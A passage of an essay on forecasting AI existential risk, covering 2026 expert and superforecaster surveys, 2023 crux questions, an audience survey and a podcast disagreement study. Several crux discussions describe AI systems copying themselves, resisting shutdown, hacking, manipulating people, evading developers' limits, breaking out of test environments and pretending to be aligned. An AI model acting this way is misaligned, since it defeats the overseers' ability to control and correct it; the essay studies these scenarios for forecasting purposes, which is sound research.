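Fast progress might also affect the later premises, because it leaves developers less time to learn how to align AI systems and governments less time to prepare. Someone who reasons this way should raise several probabilities at once. But the medal gives no direct evidence about an AI system's goals, and a forecaster who in 2022 expected people to contain a dangerous system could reasonably still expect that.

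The tournament has no record of what its participants thought of the medal. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to Hadshar.

### The 2026 surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a separate survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from summer 2025, so the same people gave forecasts at two dates.

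The question was how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the following averages for the public and for the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times.

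| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The level they most often considered likeliest rose from 7 ("technology of the decade") in 2025 to 8 ("technology of the century") by 2026.

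This relative convergence is much larger than any in the 2023 project. It happened without paired discussions or a search for cruxes, and nine months of news seem to have been enough to cause it. Most people still changed their answers little, with 74% staying within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rising by more than one level and 11% falling by more than one.

The scale also measures only the size of AI's effects, so a disaster and a golden age could both score 10. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters, who had raised their estimate of AI's importance the most, expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

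Despite the survey's title, its before-and-after comparison doesn't cover the date of AGI, but the panel's median forecasts for that date are now close. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Superforecasters also gave an earlier date than experts (2028 compared with 2030) for AI to achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. The tournament had different participants and definitions, so this comparison can't measure how far anyone moved, but the experts and superforecasters on this panel don't have the earlier groups' disagreement about speed.

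### Whether the panel forecast existential risk

The next survey, in May and June 2026, asked a question closer to the original dispute. It asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, which the 2022 tournament had defined as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. That is still far less severe than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

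| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The published summary gives no superforecaster medians for these questions and no extinction forecasts, so it can't show whether the two groups have come closer on existential risk. The survey asked these questions only once, so it also can't show whether the experts became more worried.

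These figures are not the current view of the concerned group from 2023, because the institute recruited the panel's AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists for what they know and not for being worried. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 (Rosenberg and colleagues). The panel's median expert gives a 10% chance to a less deadly catastrophe, and only on the assumption that progress is rapid. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all the panel's early forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting about superintelligence.

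A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), objected that even the slowest scenario in the panel's first survey described something close to AGI by 2030. If respondents pictured a similar world in 2026, the 2% figure is a forecast for a world with quite advanced AI and shouldn't be used as an estimate of the risk if progress stalls.

Still, the scenarios show how news about the speed of AI progress can change an estimate of risk. An expert who holds the median views in the table and thinks the slow and rapid scenarios equally likely would have an overall risk estimate of 6% for 2100. If they became certain of rapid progress, they should raise it to 10%, even if they had learned nothing new about how AI systems behave. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

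The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the experts gave 62%. As with Carlsmith's premises, the superforecasters' doubts mainly concern harm from which humanity can't recover.

### The 2023 cruxes about ability

Several of the 2023 crux questions have become more pressing since participants forecast them, but an event can resemble a crux without meeting its exact terms. In the 2026 panel, for example, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The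 Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this as a restriction on initial release because the models were already out.

Checking early also biases the result, because most of the cruxes ask whether something will happen by 2030, and before then they can resolve "yes" but not "no". Counting only the cruxes that have resolved so far therefore favours the people who expected more to happen.

One of the 2023 cruxes, about novel mathematics, is whether an AI system will be "responsible for" solving one of several famous open problems by 2030. The eligible problems are the Collatz conjecture, Hilbert's unsolved problems and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, which carry prizes of a million dollars each. The AI system wouldn't have to work alone, but researchers at Open Philanthropy would have to agree that prompts to it had produced the key pieces of the solution.

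The olympiad medal doesn't count, because contestants solve problems whose answers are already known. A proof of a special case wouldn't count either. If a company announced a full proof, the crux would stay in dispute until mathematicians had accepted the proof and the panel had judged the AI system's part in it. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert on the new panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, ten years after the crux's deadline.

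A second crux, about coding, is whether an AI will be able to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" before 1 January 2030. The closest measurement in the 2026 survey comes from METR, which added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its benchmark in May 2026. The preview had an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 3.1 hours. The panel's median forecasts for the best result by the end of 2026 had been 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, so AI had nearly reached both with more than seven months to go.

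That result puts AI much closer to meeting the crux than it was in 2023, but doesn't resolve it. A system that fails one task in five isn't reliable in the ordinary sense, and METR measures how long a task takes a person, not how many lines of code it needs. The "bug-free" requirement is an even bigger obstacle, because experienced programmers rarely promise that for 10,000 lines of their own code. A strict judge could therefore keep answering "no" long after companies had handed most of their programming to AI.

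Another crux is whether in 2030 an AI system will be more accurate than the median forecast of a team of ten superforecasters on a standard set of 100 questions. The *Astral Codex Ten* essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes frontier models running inside software that guides them through a long research process. According to the essay, people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Success on prediction markets would be strong evidence that AI is close to meeting this standard, but the question specifies a different test, to be held in 2030.

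If all three of these questions resolved "yes" tomorrow, the gap between the skeptics and the concerned group would probably stay about the same. The median skeptic's answers imply a value of information (VOI) of zero for each question. The VOI is not much higher for the concerned group. For the coding question it was about 0.001, or 0.4% of the maximum for someone who puts the risk at 25%.

Forecasts of how fast AI will advance can change without any change in views about misalignment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from a project that models AI progress, forecasts when an AI system will be so useful for coding that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it. It reports that the predicted dates are now slightly earlier and that the project's forecasters are somewhat more confident in them. A skeptic could accept those dates and still expect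 people to keep such a system under control.

### The cruxes about dangerous AI

Rosenberg and colleagues set out demanding resolution criteria for the METR question, the strongest convergent crux of 2023. Leading models must be able to make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help, obtain the resources they need, and resist being switched off outside a controlled environment. The evidence must come from the real world or from tests that closely resemble it, and if evaluators disagree, a panel of experts will try to determine what most of them think.

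METR's result for Mythos doesn't meet this standard, because it measures skill at software tasks. Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold the model doesn't meet it either, although some of the 2026 panel took that decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. An AI agent that broke out of a test environment would provide evidence on the third ability and perhaps on the second, but the crux requires an evaluator to find all three. So people can agree that this evidence doesn't resolve the question and still disagree about whether AI is already dangerous in this sense.

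A "yes" would also be weaker evidence of misalignment than it seems. The project's staff labelled the ten-minute version of the question "Evidence of misalignment", but both versions are about what models *can* do. A model that copies itself because a tester told it to shows ability and obedience. What it does without being asked would be better evidence about its goals.

Another of the 2023 cruxes, about shutdown, comes closer to that. It concerns whether developers will try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems that cost at least $10 million, after it has shown "power-seeking behavior". A single instance is enough. The qualifying behaviours, which must be autonomous, include acquiring a large amount of computing power, manipulating people, hacking, and getting round developers' attempts to limit what the system does.

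Some items on the list are easy to meet. An agent could meet the hacking condition in a test that its developers had set up badly, without any lasting wish for power. Deciding what counts as disabling a system is harder. A company might stop one training run, switch off the agents involved, take a model out of use for two weeks or cancel its release. The wording leaves unclear whether a temporary halt is enough or whether the company must give up the model. It also lacks a designated judge, and unlike most of the other cruxes, it has no deadline.

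Withholding Mythos from the public doesn't obviously resolve the crux, since a company can keep using a model it hasn't released. The US order restricted who could use two models but left them running. If a company switched off a set of agents after they had hacked someone, that would be a much stronger case, but a skeptic could object that the company had merely ended a faulty experiment. The two sides could then end up arguing about the crux's wording as well as the risk.

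Both sides might also agree that the crux had resolved but draw different conclusions from it. A successful shutdown would support the concerned group's view of misalignment, because an AI system had sought power, and also many skeptics' prediction that people would notice and stop such a system.

### Whether superforecasters reached 5%

The question that ranked highest for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament, surveyed again in 2030, will put existential risk from AI by 2100 at 5% or more. No earlier survey can resolve it.

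To get from 0.38%, the question's starting point, to 5%, they would have to multiply their odds by about 14. By the averaging rule, someone at 0.38% can coherently give at most a 7.6% chance (0.38/5) to later being at 5% or above. The question's wording may also cause trouble, because it refers to "X-risk" while the 0.38% was a forecast of extinction. In 2030 a broader definition could produce a higher number from people who hadn't changed their minds.

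The 2026 surveys offer only indirect evidence. The superforecasters on the new panel have raised their estimates of AI's importance, and they expect AGI around the middle of the century. Both could be early signs that superforecasters are moving toward 5%, but they fit equally well with superforecasters having accepted that AI is advancing quickly while still thinking humanity will cope.

Neither survey reports separate results for the 22 participants of the 2023 project or what they now think about existential risk. In 2023, each of them stated how much particular events would change their estimate. Asking them for new estimates, and why their estimates had changed, would show whether those predictions were accurate.

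## Why understanding each other's arguments was not enough

By the end of the 2023 project, skeptics and concerned participants could mostly state each other's case, but their median estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. One possible reason is that people change their minds mainly when they first hear an argument. The skeptics had already argued about AI for months in the 2022 tournament, and the concerned group worked on the subject.

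### First hearings

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who had criticized Carlsmith's chain, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

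Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. They were asked to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer, and the mean rose by only about six percentage points.

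| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One person had heard nothing about the subject before.) The groups started with similar estimates, so a higher starting point doesn't explain why people more familiar with the subject moved less. Most of the 2023 participants belong in the last two rows, where hardly anyone moved.

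The comparison has several weaknesses. Two people account for the whole fall among the experts. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, there was no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 57% of those who answered both times started at 40% or higher. The survey couldn't have detected much movement among people like the 2023 skeptics, because its lowest range was "under 5%" and someone who went from 0.1% to 4% would have counted as unchanged.

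Familiarity with the arguments may explain why further discussion had little effect, but it doesn't explain why the two groups disagreed so much in the first place.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues report that both groups in the 2023 project agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humanity, which has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, will die out within one lifetime, because the world usually changes slowly and people are hard to kill off. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people would carry on safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves, since large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

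In one of the project's video calls, Wesley, a concerned participant, asked Blake, a skeptic, to imagine a car with a stuck accelerator and no brakes. The driver is still steering and hasn't crashed, but has less and less time to react. One onlooker expects a crash without knowing exactly how it will happen, while another expects the driver to be fine because the driver has been fine so far. Blake partly accepted the comparison and wouldn't have been surprised by a crash, but thought that forecasting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between mile 1 and mile 1.1. Blake also found it suspicious that the dangerous period happened to match the lifespan of people now alive.

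They also disagreed about what the world's complexity implies. Blake thought complexity made any particular disaster less likely and would slow it down. Wesley asked why nearly all unforeseen outcomes should be good for people, since most random arrangements of the atoms in the universe contain no living humans. Teshi, another concerned participant, traced the difference to the choice of chain that Soares had criticised, with skeptics multiplying the probabilities of the steps to extinction and concerned people multiplying those of the steps to survival.

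Part of the gap comes from the difficulty of killing everyone. When the institute asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. That is a 32-fold gap, compared with 167-fold for existential catastrophe at the end of the project. On the same logarithmic scale used for Carlsmith's premises, the extra difficulty of getting from mass death to existential catastrophe accounts for about a third of the gap. This figure is rough because it compares medians and because an existential catastrophe could happen without so many deaths in five years. Wesley noticed the same thing about Blake, who gave a very large catastrophe short of extinction only a 1.5% chance, compared with 0.1% for an existential one.

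The skeptics gave specific examples of people who might survive. Claire pointed to Iqaluit, a Canadian territorial capital of nearly 10,000 people reachable only by air or sea. Ike calculated that if only the subsistence farmers of Papua New Guinea survived, more than seven million people would be left. Pascal, from the concerned group, replied that an AI system might take control gradually, and that few people would still live out of its reach by the time it could kill everyone.

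Pascal asked whether Flint, a skeptic, would change their forecast if an AI system could wipe out humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said yes. Claire, who had been thinking of how people mostly leave ants alone, agreed that people might get rid of all ants if it took so small a share of their resources. Pascal then tried to work out how powerful the AI system would have to be. If AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy would be about 66 times larger, and Pascal doubted that less than 0.1% of resources would be enough to wipe out humanity unless AI also invented radically new technology. With growth of 30% a year, the economy would be about 2,600 times larger, and Pascal thought it fairly likely that this share would be enough.

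This was an advance, but it led back to the skeptics' other starting point, that the world changes slowly. The median skeptic gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070, while the median concerned participant gave 43%. The highest forecast among the skeptics was 11.2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 15%. Kim, a skeptic, also doubted that greater power would make extinction more likely, because people would threaten a more powerful AI system less, so it would have less need to kill them.

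Historical comparisons don't settle which starting point is better. Ike argued that humans have never set out to destroy a species because they feared it, but acknowledged that they have driven many to extinction unintentionally. Many other species are still alive. To get a base rate from this history, someone has to decide which animals to count, over what period, and whether people would be more like mammoths or ants. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about these extinctions, so facts can change a starting point. But Rosenberg and colleagues considered a detailed study of worldviews outside the project's scope, and nobody measured how much of the gap existed before participants considered any evidence about AI.

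### Trust in long arguments

A second explanation is that the groups trust different kinds of reasoning. Blake told Wesley that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. Gus, another skeptic, had come to distrust thought experiments after spending time on them at college. Stella, who was in the concerned group, clearly described the skeptics' case that the arguments for AI risk have several steps, little direct evidence and vague terms such as "intelligence", and that arguments of that type are often wrong.

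A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project argued that if a long argument about the future fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence that it isn't good enough to be an exception to the poor record of such arguments. The commenter compared this to academic philosophy, where many arguments have plausible premises but convince almost nobody except their inventors.

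Another reader thought the concerned group might have no special liking for theory. Nobody has ever built AGI, or a technology that could kill every human, or a supply chain that could sustain itself without people. A skeptic only has to point to this history. Anyone who expects the future to be different has to explain why with a theory, probably one with several steps. The first reader agreed but didn't think this helped the concerned group much, because people who want to be right should usually avoid positions that are hard to argue for, whatever makes them hard.

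I find neither reply decisive.

 

The claim that long arguments have a poor record is plausible, but nobody in the project counted such arguments and checked how many had failed. Blake's example was Y2K, the fear that computers would break down when the year 2000 began, but it is ambiguous because programmers spent years fixing the problem beforehand. Precedent can also mislead forecasters, as it did in 2022, when both groups' median forecasts for AI winning gold at the mathematical olympiad were years too late. Choosing a precedent for advanced AI, whether Y2K or *Homo sapiens*, also requires some theory about which similarities matter.

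The skeptics also used theory. Eve, one of them, brought to the forum an argument by Andrei Plakhov, who works on AI at the Russian company Yandex. It responds to a thought experiment in which an AI system with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible kills everyone, because people might interfere and it could use the Earth's resources for paper clips. Plakhov argued that engineers don't set goals like that. They use regularisation, a technique that makes small and simple solutions part of the goal. A real system would try to make a lot of paper clips in a limited time and at a limited cost, so a plan that used up the Earth would score worse than an ordinary one. Plakhov still expected a system with a badly chosen goal to steal, evade taxes and injure people, but he didn't expect it to end the world.

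Wesley replied that few researchers who worry about AI rely on the paper-clip story, and cited a mathematical paper on power-seeking that also covers systems with bounded goals. When Eve objected that the paper never mentions regularisation, Wesley answered that its results apply to a wide class of systems, including those whose rewards level off as Plakhov described. Dean, another skeptic, thought the paper failed to account for how intricate the goals of a general AI system would be. Eve eventually took the blame for the heated tone, and Wesley suggested looking for a question precise enough to forecast. Both sides were reasoning from theory, and they disagreed about which theory fits the systems developers will actually build.

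Different standards of evidence are probably part of the explanation, but they can't be most of it unless the skeptics badly underestimated how they would react to a frightening demonstration. If their main objection were the lack of real-world evidence, such a demonstration should change their forecasts a lot. Nine of the eleven skeptics said they would be more worried if METR found the dangerous abilities described in the 2023 crux, but the forecast of Flint, the median skeptic by value of information on that question, would rise only from 1.1% to 1.3%. Purely theoretical progress would also affect many skeptics. Seven of the ten who answered said they would be less worried if researchers found a solution to the alignment problem that worked in principle, as did all eight concerned participants who answered.

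It would also help to know whether the concerned participants trust long arguments on other subjects. If they do, they are applying a general method, which may be good or bad. If they trust such arguments only about AI, the first reader's suspicion of bias becomes more plausible. Rosenberg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in a much larger set of arguments. They used language models to analyse what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from 2018 to March 2026. Two models independently broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and premises, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. An earlier version of the paper sorted the premises into four types: definitional, factual, causal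 and moral. The current version separates forecasts from claims about present facts, and calls the moral type "evaluative".

The researchers found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and removed the pairs that came from a single speaker. In 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs, the models judged that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. They then looked for "root" disagreements, meaning those that wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled some other disagreement first. The table compares the types of these roots with the types of premises that the speakers used. (The definitional row is what remains after subtracting the others from 100%.)

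| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements concern causes or forecasts. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the dangers of AI are manageable, while his fellow computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system forever. The models found three root disagreements between them, about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures against new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. The last is a disagreement about starting points, much like the one between Blake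 and Wesley.

Values seem to matter less here than they did for Carlsmith's last premise, probably because nearly everyone thinks extinction would be terrible, while people can reasonably disagree about how bad it would be for AI systems to take permanent control.

Across all the AI topics in the podcast study, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47. This fits the second reader's idea that people who predict a break with the past have to argue more, but the difference is less than half a premise. Within a topic, optimists and pessimists also used a similar mix of premise types. If the two sides trust long arguments to different degrees, that must show up mainly in how strongly they believe the conclusions, which the study didn't measure.

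Koçak and colleagues note that their results agree with those of the 2023 project, where months of discussion also revealed few moral conflicts. But podcast guests aren't superforecasters, they rarely have to defend a probability, and many of the paired guests never spoke to each other. About three quarters of the conclusions in the whole study depended on at least one unstated premise that the models had filled in. Two human reviewers checked the extraction of 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover the harder judgment about which disagreements are roots.

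### One attitude behind every answer

A skeptic might give low answers to many separate questions because of a single general attitude, such as confidence that people usually cope. If so, splitting a premise into sub-steps would spread the disagreement over all of them without isolating anything. A simple model makes this more precise. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the probability that person *i* gives to sub-step *j*. Then

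log-odds(*p*ᵢⱼ) = *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *a*ᵢ is the person's general attitude, *b*ⱼ is how likely people on average consider the sub-step, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the person's view of that particular sub-step. If two people differ only in *a*, their log-odds differ by the same amount on every sub-step. The attitude doesn't need to be extreme to produce a large gap. In the earlier example of a misalignment premise with three equal sub-steps, the two people's estimates for the premise differ tenfold if one person's odds on each sub-step are a little over five times the other's. Persuading the skeptic about one sub-step would leave the attitude and the other two gaps in place.

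Blake's call with Wesley gives this idea some support. Wesley thought nearly all the danger came from two unsolved problems: supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and dealing with systems that only pretend to be aligned. Blake said current safeguards didn't look sufficient and people might not invent better ones in time. Blake admitted that this might seem inconsistent with a forecast of about one in a thousand, and Wesley couldn't see how those answers led to such a low number. The moderator suggested that Blake was giving most of the probability to the countless outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Blake's low total seems to have come more from this general view than from the individual steps.

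There is also good evidence that skeptics don't have a general tendency to give low answers to every question about AI. The superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's chain gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises. In the 2023 project, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Flint gave a 75% chance that an AI-controlled robot could assemble a complicated model car by 2030, while Yael, from the concerned group, gave 33%.

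The podcast study had a similar result. Among pairs with at least one identifiable disagreement, the models found an average of about 1.7 roots per pair, so most of these disagreements came down to one or two points. The true average may be higher, because the models could compare only premises that both speakers had stated or implied.

The evidence better fits a narrower attitude, which is confidence that people notice trouble and recover from it. Someone with that confidence could accept fast progress and hard alignment problems but still give low probabilities on every question about what happens next. That would explain why the superforecasters and Carlsmith diverged so sharply on what would happen after misaligned systems started doing damage.

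To test this, researchers would need the same people to estimate the probability of every sub-step, assuming the earlier ones hold. They could then subtract the average answer to each sub-step from each person's answer and see whether a single factor explains most of the remaining differences between people. The survey should also include questions unrelated to AI, such as whether a small nuclear exchange would escalate or whether governments would contain an engineered virus. If the people who expect AI disasters to spread also expect these other disasters to spread, the attitude isn't specifically about AI.

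If researchers recruit one group for very high overall risk estimates and another for very low ones, the groups will probably differ on several steps of the argument at once, and their answers will look correlated even if no general attitude exists. A large sample of people with a wide range of overall estimates would avoid this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar survey of AI experts. It examines how their agreement with statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" correlates with their other beliefs, their preferred timelines and their knowledge of AI safety. But agreement with a general statement isn't an estimate of a step in an argument, so such a survey can't show how an attitude affects the estimates for a chain of steps.

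Correlated answers also wouldn't prove that people are answering from a general attitude, because the premises themselves may be correlated, as Carlsmith acknowledged. To help distinguish the two cases, researchers could give a random half of the participants new evidence that bears on only one sub-step, such as evidence about how easily testers can detect a hidden goal. If participants judge each sub-step separately, only that answer should change. If they start from a total that feels right and choose their answers to match, they may lower one answer and raise another to compensate.

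### Loyalty, incentives and personality

The institute deliberately chose people with extreme estimates, which explains why the gap was so wide at the start. It also chose people who could explain their views well. They may have been unusually hard to persuade because they had already thought about the obvious objections, but this is speculation, since the project did not include a less articulate group for comparison.

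Group loyalty is an even more speculative explanation. Each group expected to learn more if its own authorities changed their minds than if the other side's did. This could reflect loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people saw such a change as a sign of convincing new evidence. The project didn't separate the two explanations. A concerned participant who trusts alignment researchers because they know the subject would give the same answers as one who wants to stay on good terms with them.

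James, a skeptic, said his forecast was low partly because AI safety researchers were so worried, and worried people are more likely to prevent a disaster. He suspected that their forecasts might be high partly because people like him weren't worried enough. If both were true, each side could understand the other perfectly and still treat the other's opinion as a reason to keep its own.

The reader who criticised long arguments also thought that the two sides had different incentives. If people working on AI safety are right, they are among the most important people in history, and a story of doom and rescue can give life an almost religious meaning. A superforecaster who moved from 0.1% to 2% would lose very little. This suspicion is reasonable, but it also applies to superforecasters, who have built their reputations on not overreacting and might worry about looking foolish if they became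 alarmed about extinction. There are no measurements to support either suspicion. The project paid people by the hour, so the pay gave them no reason to hold out or give in.

The evidence about personality consists mostly of the staff's impressions. The skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered emails more readily, so Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that they may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. The report gives no personality test results for either group. The skeptics spent some of their extra hours on reading and meetings that the institute had suggested only to them, and other jobs and deadlines could explain the rest.
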